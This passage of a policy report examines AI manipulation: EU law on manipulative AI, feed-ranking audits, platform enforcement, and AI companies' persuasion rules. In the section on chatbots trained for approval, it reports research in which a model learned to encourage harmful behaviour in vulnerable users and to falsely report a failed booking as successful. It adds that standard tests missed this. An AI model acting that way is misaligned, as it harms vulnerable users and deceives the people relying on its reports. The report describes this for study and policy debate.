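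It is harder to prove that the chatbot changed her decision. Suppose the lender had tested a plain offer and the tailored pitch on two similar groups of 1,000 people, and 120 people took the loan in the first group and 200 in the second. If the pitch put nobody off, it changed about 80 decisions. But nobody can tell which 80 of the 200 borrowers would otherwise have refused, and the chance that any given borrower is one of them is only 40%. On the Commission's reading, the test could be enough, because it shows that the pitch can change decisions. On a literal reading, the lender could argue that this woman would probably have borrowed anyway.

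That argument is stronger the more desperate she is. Someone who expects to lose her home next week might take the same loan after reading a plain leaflet, so the pitch may make the least difference to the decisions of the people who most need protection. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't fully solve this problem. Its text doesn't include the condition that the person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken, but the European Commission gives "material distortion" the same meaning in both bans.

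The test also can't show that the pitch impaired anyone's judgement. If the loan were cheap and suitable, the same figures might mean the chatbot had helped 80 more people notice a good offer. An investigator could ask borrowers in both groups what they would owe each month and whether they could afford it. If the people who got the tailored pitch understood less, that would suggest fear had impaired their judgement. If they understood just as much, the lender could plausibly claim to have persuaded them lawfully.

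Suppose the chatbot also explained that its job was to sell loans, told her that she would be €84 short each month and suggested free debt advice. She might still borrow, and the lender might still be liable under consumer credit law for letting her. But it would be hard to argue that the chatbot had impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

### What the ban leaves out

One criticism of Article 5(1)(a) is that it leaves out most everyday manipulation. A companion app may beg its user not to log off, or a shop's chatbot may make a customer feel guilty about cancelling a subscription. The person loses a few minutes or a few euros each time, and it may be impossible to prove that the system changed any single decision. The European Commission confirms that manipulative systems are in principle outside the ban if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

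One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life, including giving up smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It does not mention consent here, although it does in its example of a language course.

If the ban exists to protect people's well-being, this is loss of the wrong, because the chatbot's results are good and there is nothing to object to. But it is a definition failure if the ban exists to protect people's control over their own decisions, because the chatbot still influences them in a way they can't notice. The Commission gives both autonomy and well-being as reasons for the ban, so the ban's stated purpose doesn't settle which failure this is.

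The ban is also difficult to apply to companion apps because their effects build up slowly. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate, and would apply the ban to a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of serious harm. But Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the AI Act was not designed with such relationships in mind. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law, the EU KIDS Act, which would bar companions that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for harm that may only emerge over time.

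Defenders of the narrow ban can reply that a wider one would cover ordinary persuasion. Without the harm condition, a charity whose chatbot told a true and very sad story, or a running app that appealed to its users' vanity, might have to prove that it had not impaired anyone's judgement. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the highest fines.

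This is a good reason not to fine a company 7% of its turnover for making users feel guilty. It is a weaker objection to milder rules in other laws, such as EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues for extending consumer law to the full range of unfair digital practices, because companies that profit from engagement have predictable reasons to use manipulative design.

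But consumer law can't fill the whole gap, because it covers only commercial practices. If a campaign group had run the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks, its users would have bought nothing. A slight change in one person's opinion would also be hard to call significant harm, even if the same change in a million people could decide a close vote.

Parliament and the member states later adopted a ban without either disputed element. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The new text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires no proof of a changed decision or of significant harm. A more realistic image falls more clearly within the ban. Consent works well here because a person can agree or refuse before anyone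 makes the image. Asking people to approve every argument before they hear it would be much harder.

### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, is wider than the AI Act's ban in some respects, because it requires neither significant harm nor the use of AI. It bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The usual targets are "dark patterns", such as a bright button for accepting and a faint grey link for refusing. Where a dark pattern uses AI and is likely to cause significant harm, the European Commission considers that it can also be a prohibited technique under the AI Act.

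Article 25 would probably not help the woman with the loan, because it covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and not a lender's own chatbot. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Selling a loan to a consumer is a commercial practice, so the exclusion would apply even if the chatbot ran on a marketplace.

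It is also unclear how far a rule about interfaces covers persuasive speech. The button layout on an ordinary website is easy to separate from advert text, but a chatbot's interface is the conversation itself, so the lender could replace a misleading button with a well-chosen sentence about eviction.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would close part of this gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 of the proposal is worded similarly to Article 25 but covers every trader with an online interface, including lenders.

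Under that article, an interface would be illegal if it is "likely to" deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An authority would therefore not have to prove that a particular borrower had changed her mind or that the harm was significant. The proposal also blacklists certain deceptive designs. The Commission could extend that list without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

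The proposal's definition of vulnerability could also cover the woman in the loan example, who is afraid of losing her home, because it includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability.

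The proposed rules on personalization are narrower. They would ban adverts targeted through profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses specially protected data such as health or religion. Data about debts is not specially protected. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalized adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the article on advertising. A separate article would forbid harmful personalized prices for people the trader knows to be vulnerable. It could apply if the chatbot raised the interest rate because the woman was desperate, but not if it offered everyone the same 40% rate and tailored only the argument.

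Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes several of the new prohibitions but objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. That is a serious weakness in cases like the loan, because the woman can't object to a use of her fears that she doesn't know about. By mid-November, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not taken positions. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the law entered into force.

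### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's bans already apply, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. If OpenAI's own chatbot sold the loan, the case would go to the AI Office, but a lender that built its chatbot on another company's model would answer to a national authority.

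Some countries were not ready when enforcement began. Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor four days later, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Authorities appear to have announced no decision or fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had already considered in May whether to change the list of banned practices. Most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to, but they said they had little practical experience and few concrete cases to judge by.

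## Recommender systems and content people regret

Authorities have barely begun to enforce the EU's ban on manipulative AI, but the European Commission has already acted against social media feeds under the Digital Services Act. Even without deceiving anyone, a feed can keep a person watching until one in the morning. The person may enjoy each video and still regret the evening.

### How a feed ranks posts

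A recommender system has to choose from far more posts than anyone could read. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million people use X, formerly Twitter, each day and post around 400 million times, but each person reads only a few hundred posts. The software removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user, ranks them and adds adverts.

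A social media company wants people to enjoy themselves and stay, because it earns money by showing them adverts. That goal is too vague to rank posts by, so the recommender system predicts engagement as a sign of what people want. Engagement is measured behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, reposting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

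The system predicts how likely the user is to engage in each way, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. A post insulting the user's home town has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 and appears above the photo.

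This system is designed to show people relevant content, and that relevance is also the company's best defence. People resent spam partly because the sender ignores what they want. A social media company builds each feed from the user's own behaviour, so it can say that it shows people only what they have chosen.

### Clickbait that keeps its promise

Clickbait is a headline that promises more than the item gives, such as "Plumber reveals the one thing you should never pour down a sink" above an article about the plumber's career that never names the thing. A feed that ranks by clicks alone rewards clickbait, because readers have already clicked by the time they are disappointed. Counting viewing time helps if disappointed readers leave at once, but an article can keep them reading by delaying the answer.

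Now suppose the publisher improves the article. The first line says that the thing in the headline is cooking fat, and the rest correctly explains how fat blocks pipes. The headline is as tempting as before, but it no longer misleads anyone. If the problem with clickbait is the broken promise, the improved article no longer has that problem, and a rule against clickbait has no reason to cover it.

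The reader may still have a complaint. Suppose she opened the app to answer her sister, read about the sink, read six more articles that matched their headlines, and closed the app without writing to her sister. She objects that the feed picked articles that would hold her attention, when she would have picked something else. A defender of the feed can answer that she kept reading because she wanted to. Whether people want the posts that hold their attention is partly a factual question, and Milli's team tested it on Twitter.

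### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users online and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that participants couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They needed this comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

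Participants then read both sets of tweets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table compares the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected with the most recent ones, in standard deviations, which measure how much answers usually vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small.

| What participants reported | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
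|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author was angry (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author was angry (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Author was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking generally shows people tweets they dislike. But the ranking favoured angry, hostile political tweets, and people wanted its political selection less than the political tweets they would have seen without it. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

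Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they read every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The audit also measured only immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months.

Better writing might not close the gap between what people engage with and what they want. A witty, accurate attack on the other party may draw more replies than a clumsy one, but readers may have no greater wish to see it.

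### Choices and considered judgments

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour or may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. On this view, a man who asks for documentaries but watches cooking videos wants cooking videos. Critics of engagement ranking reply that people often click and linger automatically, and that their calm judgments are better evidence of their interests. Even when people choose to engage with something, such as an argument with a neighbour about parking, they aren't necessarily asking for more of it.

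Evidence from X suggests that replies are often like the argument about parking. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 and had a language model label the values that posts expressed, such as caring, tradition or security. They compared these with the values each user said they held, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that the ranking promoted scored −0.15, a weak negative relationship.

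The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the researchers repeated the study, the Republican figure was slightly positive. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and among Democrats ran slightly against them, which would make sense if people often reply to object. Since X gives replies so much weight, users who object to a post may be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but have not tested it directly. Their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

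If a repost is stronger evidence of interest than an angry reply, a company could trust people's choices and still serve them better by giving reposts more weight. That would settle part of the dispute without asking users what they would want on reflection.

Ranking posts by what people say they want to see also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per person by whether that person wanted to see tweets like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. They were less hostile towards the reader's own side but about as hostile towards the other. People may sincerely want a feed that flatters them. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find more civil tweets from the other side.

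Platforms can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Many already use surveys and "show less" buttons to some extent, and experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using surveys in ranking can help retain users. But companies have far more clicks than survey answers to learn from, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

### Products that look better than they are

Both clicks and survey answers can mislead if people are slow to find out that something is bad. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this delay in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad. A good one never disappoints her, and a bad one eventually does. Some bad products start out "glossy", meaning their faults are hidden. A mobile game, for example,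 might have impressive graphics and let new players win easily.

A glossy product does not disappoint the user while the gloss lasts. The gloss wears off at rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. After that, the product can disappoint her like any other bad one.

The user knows that glossy products exist and correctly estimates the odds that a product is glossy. She grows more confident in a product the longer it goes without disappointing her, and the platform charges exactly what she expects the product to be worth. At first, the platform knows only what she knows. It offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good, and switches to the next most likely one when that product disappoints her.

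Once the platform has enough data about users similar to a given consumer, it knows from the start which products will be glossy for her. She doesn't realise this, so she infers nothing from what it offers her. Only bad products are glossy in the model, so the platform can either steer her away from them or sell her one while it still looks glossy.

A simplified example with two apps and two months shows how the platform decides. A good app is worth $90 a month to the user, and a bad one is worth nothing. Out of every four apps, two are good, one is bad and glossy, and one is bad without gloss, so the user will pay $45 for her first month with any app. A bad app without gloss disappoints her by the end of that month. The platform knows that app A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that app B isn't glossy, which gives B a two in three chance of being good.

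Suppose gloss lasts for both months. If an app hasn't disappointed her after one month, she can rule out only that it is bad and has no gloss, so she thinks it has a two in three chance of being good and will pay $60 for the second month. If the platform starts with A, it earns $45 and then $60, a total of $105. If it starts with B, it earns $45, and then either $60 if B is good or $45 from switching her to A if B is bad, for an average total of $100. The platform therefore starts with A, and she pays $105 without getting anything of value.

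Suppose gloss wears off so quickly that every bad app disappoints her within the first month. If an app hasn't disappointed her by then, she will pay the full $90 for a second month. Starting with A earns the platform $45, and then another $45 from switching to B. Starting with B earns it an average of $120, so it starts with B.

| | Gloss lasts both months | Gloss wears off in the first month |
|---|---|---|
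| Platform's average income if it starts with A | $105 | $90 |
| Platform's average income if it starts with B | $100 | $120 |
| User's average result if the platform can't tell the apps apart and picks at random | Loses $42.50 | Loses $15 |
| User's average result if the platform knows that A is glossy | Loses $105 | Breaks even |

(The user loses on average even when the platform picks at random because the example assumes that one of the two apps is glossy. Over all possible pairs of apps, she would break even.)

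The platform's knowledge makes her $15 better off if gloss fades quickly and $62.50 worse off if it lasts. When gloss lasts, starting with B would cost the platform only $5 and leave her $125 better off on average. A small gain in profit can therefore come with a large loss to the user.

More products can make this worse. If each app has a one in four chance of being glossy, the chance that a platform has at least one glossy app is 44% with two apps and 94% with ten. The platform chooses what to show, so users may not get the benefit that a wider range usually brings buyers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding a product harms users on average if gloss lasts long enough, users have similar expectations of every product, and the platform already has enough products.

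People give a feed their attention rather than their money. A polished video that gives bad investment advice could seem good for years, because viewers may not discover the mistake until they need their savings. Using AI to improve only the presentation would make the video more appealing while leaving the advice bad, but if AI also corrected the advice, viewers would get what the video seems to offer.

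The model is theoretical and uses no data from real platforms. It also depends on the user suspecting nothing. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than her favourite product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer profit from its knowledge. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary published by the Brookings Institution, says that telling users about the risk may not change their behaviour much. It also discusses limiting the size of platforms, but says this may be too blunt.

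### Changing what people want

In the model, the user's idea of a good product never changes, but a feed might change it. Suppose a woman is interested in gardening, local news and chess. The feed shows her more and more quarrels between chess players, because these hold her attention, and after a year she wants little else. Both her clicks and her survey answers now indicate that the feed suits her. If a bad recommendation is one that the user doesn't want, the feed no longer makes bad recommendations, but only because it changed what she wants. This is a definition failure, and asking her more carefully what she wants would not correct it.

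*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the argument that training a system to maximise people's feedback gives it an incentive to influence those people, including by changing their preferences. Earlier work by Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter audit, found such incentives in recommender systems. Researchers have proposed remedies, but it is unclear whether any would work without unrealistic assumptions.

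It is also hard to decide which preferences to judge the feed by. If we used only the woman's old preferences, we would have to condemn a teacher who gave her a new interest, but if we used only her new ones, we would approve of any change that lasted. A better test is the one Crisp applies to advertising, which is whether she would reject the desire if she learned how it arose. She might be glad that the feed introduced her to chess but angry to learn that it gave her a taste for quarrels because quarrels kept her watching.

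Companies can try to discourage clickbait by rewarding a system for long-term satisfaction instead of the next click, but some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when systems are trained for long-term results. A system rewarded only for the next click gains little by slowly changing someone's tastes. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot over as many as ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harm, but they thought their training method was too unstable at that length to show much.

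### Chatbots trained for approval

Companies can also train chatbots on users' approval, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams and colleagues studied the effects on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

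In one setting, users described personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but the few whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their backgrounds and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles did not need to describe these users as gullible, and nobody had instructed the chatbot to look for vulnerable people. It got the most approval by treating the two groups differently, so the manipulation was a form of personalization.

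An average score can hide harmful advice to a small group of users. If a chatbot's advice deserves 9 out of 10 for 98% of users and 1 out of 10 for the rest, its average is 8.84. Standard tests may also miss the problem, because their questions lack the personal details that prompt the bad advice. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model, even though its advice to those users was harmful.

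The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a second setting, where the chatbot's travel booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped doing this and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

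All of these users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward manipulation. They are still good evidence that training can produce targeted manipulation if a few people reward it.

Outsiders would find such targeting hard to detect. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), a former Twitter researcher points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Users also tell chatbots the secrets and weaknesses that a feed has to infer. An auditor could ask users to donate their conversations, but if 2% of users were vulnerable, a sample of 100 would include only about two of them, and those two might decline.

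### Legal action over addictive design

The European Commission's cases against social media companies largely avoid judging individual posts. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalised recommender system" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argues that constantly rewarding people with new content puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use.

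In July, the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta over Instagram and Facebook. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it suggests that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

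The rules behind these cases require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' well-being. Unlike the Act's ban on deceptive interfaces, they apply even when no one is deceived. Better posts would not resolve the Commission's complaint and could make the problem worse, because a feed has no end, and one full of excellent videos is probably harder to leave than one full of poor ones. The Commission lists personalized recommendations, which platforms usually cite in their own defence, among the addictive features.

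Content matters more in a second case against TikTok, which the Commission announced in November 2026. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which a feed repeatedly shows young or vulnerable people material that may harm their mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research which found that TikTok's feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health into a stream of depressive and suicidal content.

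Some of those videos might be sincere, well-made accounts of depression that would comfort a viewer who saw just one. Fifty in a row could do harm, although a moderator judging each video separately might find no reason to remove any. People also find videos without the feed's recommendations. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

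TikTok rejects both sets of findings. It called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). It described the second as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

The companies may also have a good legal argument. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan accepts that compulsive use is a serious harm but points out that the Act does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Companies could therefore argue that they could not have known the law required them to turn these features off. Morgan thinks the Commission should have published guidelines first, and expects final decisions in 2027 or later.

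A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict was for $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*) and concerned the platforms' addictive design (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

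The judge upheld the verdict in June 2026, and both companies appealed in July. The Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta disputes the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

A regulator can demand screen-time breaks without judging what people should watch. Making a recommender system rely less on engagement is harder, because the company needs something else to rank posts by. The Twitter audit suggests that if Meta relied more on what users say they want, its feeds might show people fewer angry posts but also fewer posts from their political opponents.

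## AI companies' rules on persuasion and manipulation

A social media company ranks posts that other people have written, and it usually can't tell how they wrote them. An AI company can see the instructions as well as the result. Suppose a heart charity asks a chatbot for 10,000 fundraising letters to its past donors, all accurate and each tailored to something its reader is known to fear. One man's father died of a heart attack at 52, and he is now 51. A widow who lives alone worries that nobody would find her if she collapsed. Each letter may look to its reader like an ordinary appeal. The AI company can see that the charity asked for letters based on fear, so it could have a rule about such requests.

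### What customers may not do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for the people and businesses that use their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. They also ban spam, fraud and impersonation. They don't define manipulation or spam, so a customer can't tell from the policy whether a true message can be manipulative, or whether a useful but unsolicited message is spam.

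OpenAI is much more precise about politics. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate can get help with a speech she will give herself. But her campaign can't use a model to write individualized emails to voters, even if someone checks each email before it goes out, or to decide which donor should get which message. The ban applies even if the emails are true, well written and labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

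Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more permissive about campaigning and more detailed about deception. (ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.) Anthropic used to restrict campaign and lobbying content in general, but narrowed those restrictions in September 2025 (*Usage policy update*, 2025). When Anthropic tests its models on elections, it now treats requests to create campaign content as legitimate.

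Most of Anthropic's remaining political rules are about concealment. Customers may not create fake people or news outlets, hide who is paying for a message meant to sway public opinion, or send voters mass automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. Under these clauses, a campaign that labels its emails honestly can have Anthropic's model Claude write to 10,000 voters, though it can't use ChatGPT to do this.

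Anthropic also forbids products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. The wording is close to that of the ban in the EU's AI Act, but Anthropic left out the two conditions that are hardest to prove, a changed decision and significant harm. A companion app that makes users feel guilty about logging off could therefore break Anthropic's rule without breaking the EU's.

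The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans spam, phishing and fraud. It bans several other acts, such as impersonating someone or presenting a model's text as purely human work, only if the customer does them "in order to deceive".

The table sorts the main clauses by what a reviewer would have to examine.

| Company | What customers may not do | What the rule turns on |
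|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Send spam | Not defined |
| OpenAI | Manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities | Method |
| OpenAI | Mass-produce or automate campaign messages | Scale and purpose |
| Anthropic | Spread false or misleading political information | Content |
| Anthropic | Use fake personas or hide a sponsor | Disclosure |
| Anthropic | Send voters mass messages that conceal their artificial origin | Scale and disclosure |
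| Anthropic | Offer products that impair decisions by manipulation | Method and effect |
| Anthropic | Exploit people's age, disability or hardship through deceptive or abusive practices | Method |
| Google | Impersonate people or claim human authorship in order to deceive | Disclosure and purpose |

A customer can comply with the rule on false political information by making the content more accurate, but that does little to satisfy the other rules. The clauses on method are the most likely to cover the heart charity. They are also the vaguest, because none of the three companies tells customers how to distinguish a manipulative appeal from a moving one.

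### How a model may influence its own user

The companies have separate rules for how a model should treat the person it is talking to. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version organized around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

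In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one and quotes a passage about someone who may come to regret sending an angry email. Under this passage, the model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. A recommender system that ranked posts by a guess at people's considered judgments would make the same mistake unless it let them correct the guess.

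The new version also has several pages on using what the model knows about a user. According to Mowshowitz, the model should work this information in "silently or naturally" when possible. That is sensible when a chatbot recommends a small dehumidifier to someone with a small bathroom. But it would also hide that a chatbot had used someone's fear of embarrassment to choose its sales pitch, so the rules on honesty and agency have to prohibit that use.

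OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that in October 2025 the company added a section to its rules for ChatGPT that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The section has "root" authority, so neither the user nor a business that builds on the model can override it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also committed not to use system messages, the standing instructions that users don't normally see, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That would rule out the kind of hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot about basic income.

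Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more guidance on how Claude may influence people. Claude may appeal to a person's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles Crisp's test for advertising, except that Crisp asked how the person being influenced would react.

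These standards protect users, not third parties such as the heart charity's donors. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty standards to Claude's own sincere assertions, and treats helping a customer persuade other people as a question of avoiding harm. So Claude could be barred from frightening the charity's fundraiser into a decision but still be allowed to help the fundraiser frighten donors, if that broke no other rule.

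One commitment in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers both situations. The company promised not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation with its models, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves such red lines unchanged. The charity's letters are plainly both targeted and scaled, but whether they are manipulation is still open. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new version applies here, which is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

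Models don't always follow these documents either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their makers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic later gave newer models 600 election requests, half of them harmful, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. Anthropic's example of a harmful request is an attempt to get election misinformation, which is easier to recognise than a factually true letter that exploits the reader's fear.

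### Persuasion as a reason to delay a release

Usage policies restrict what customers can do with a released model. The companies also have frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. Its highest level of persuasion risk was for models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

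In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and limited the new version to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that helps people detect AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that this "strikes me as a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". He wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. The researcher added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released.

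Terms of service can replace part of what OpenAI gave up. They let OpenAI ban propagandists it catches, as it did with the accounts from China and Russia. But they give it no reason to withhold a model much more persuasive than the last one, and they do nothing about customers it doesn't catch.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new danger level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This definition focuses on consequences, although DeepMind's own researchers had already argued that looking only at consequences leaves out part of what is wrong with manipulation.

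### Two kinds of harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of AI output that are likely to change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output gives them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" people's control over their decisions or the quality of those decisions. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

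This is closest to the philosophical accounts that explain manipulation in terms of bad reasoning. It does not require the influence to be hidden, although El-Sayed and colleagues treat covertness as an important sign of manipulation. It also depends on an output's likely effects, so nobody has to decide whether a language model has intentions.

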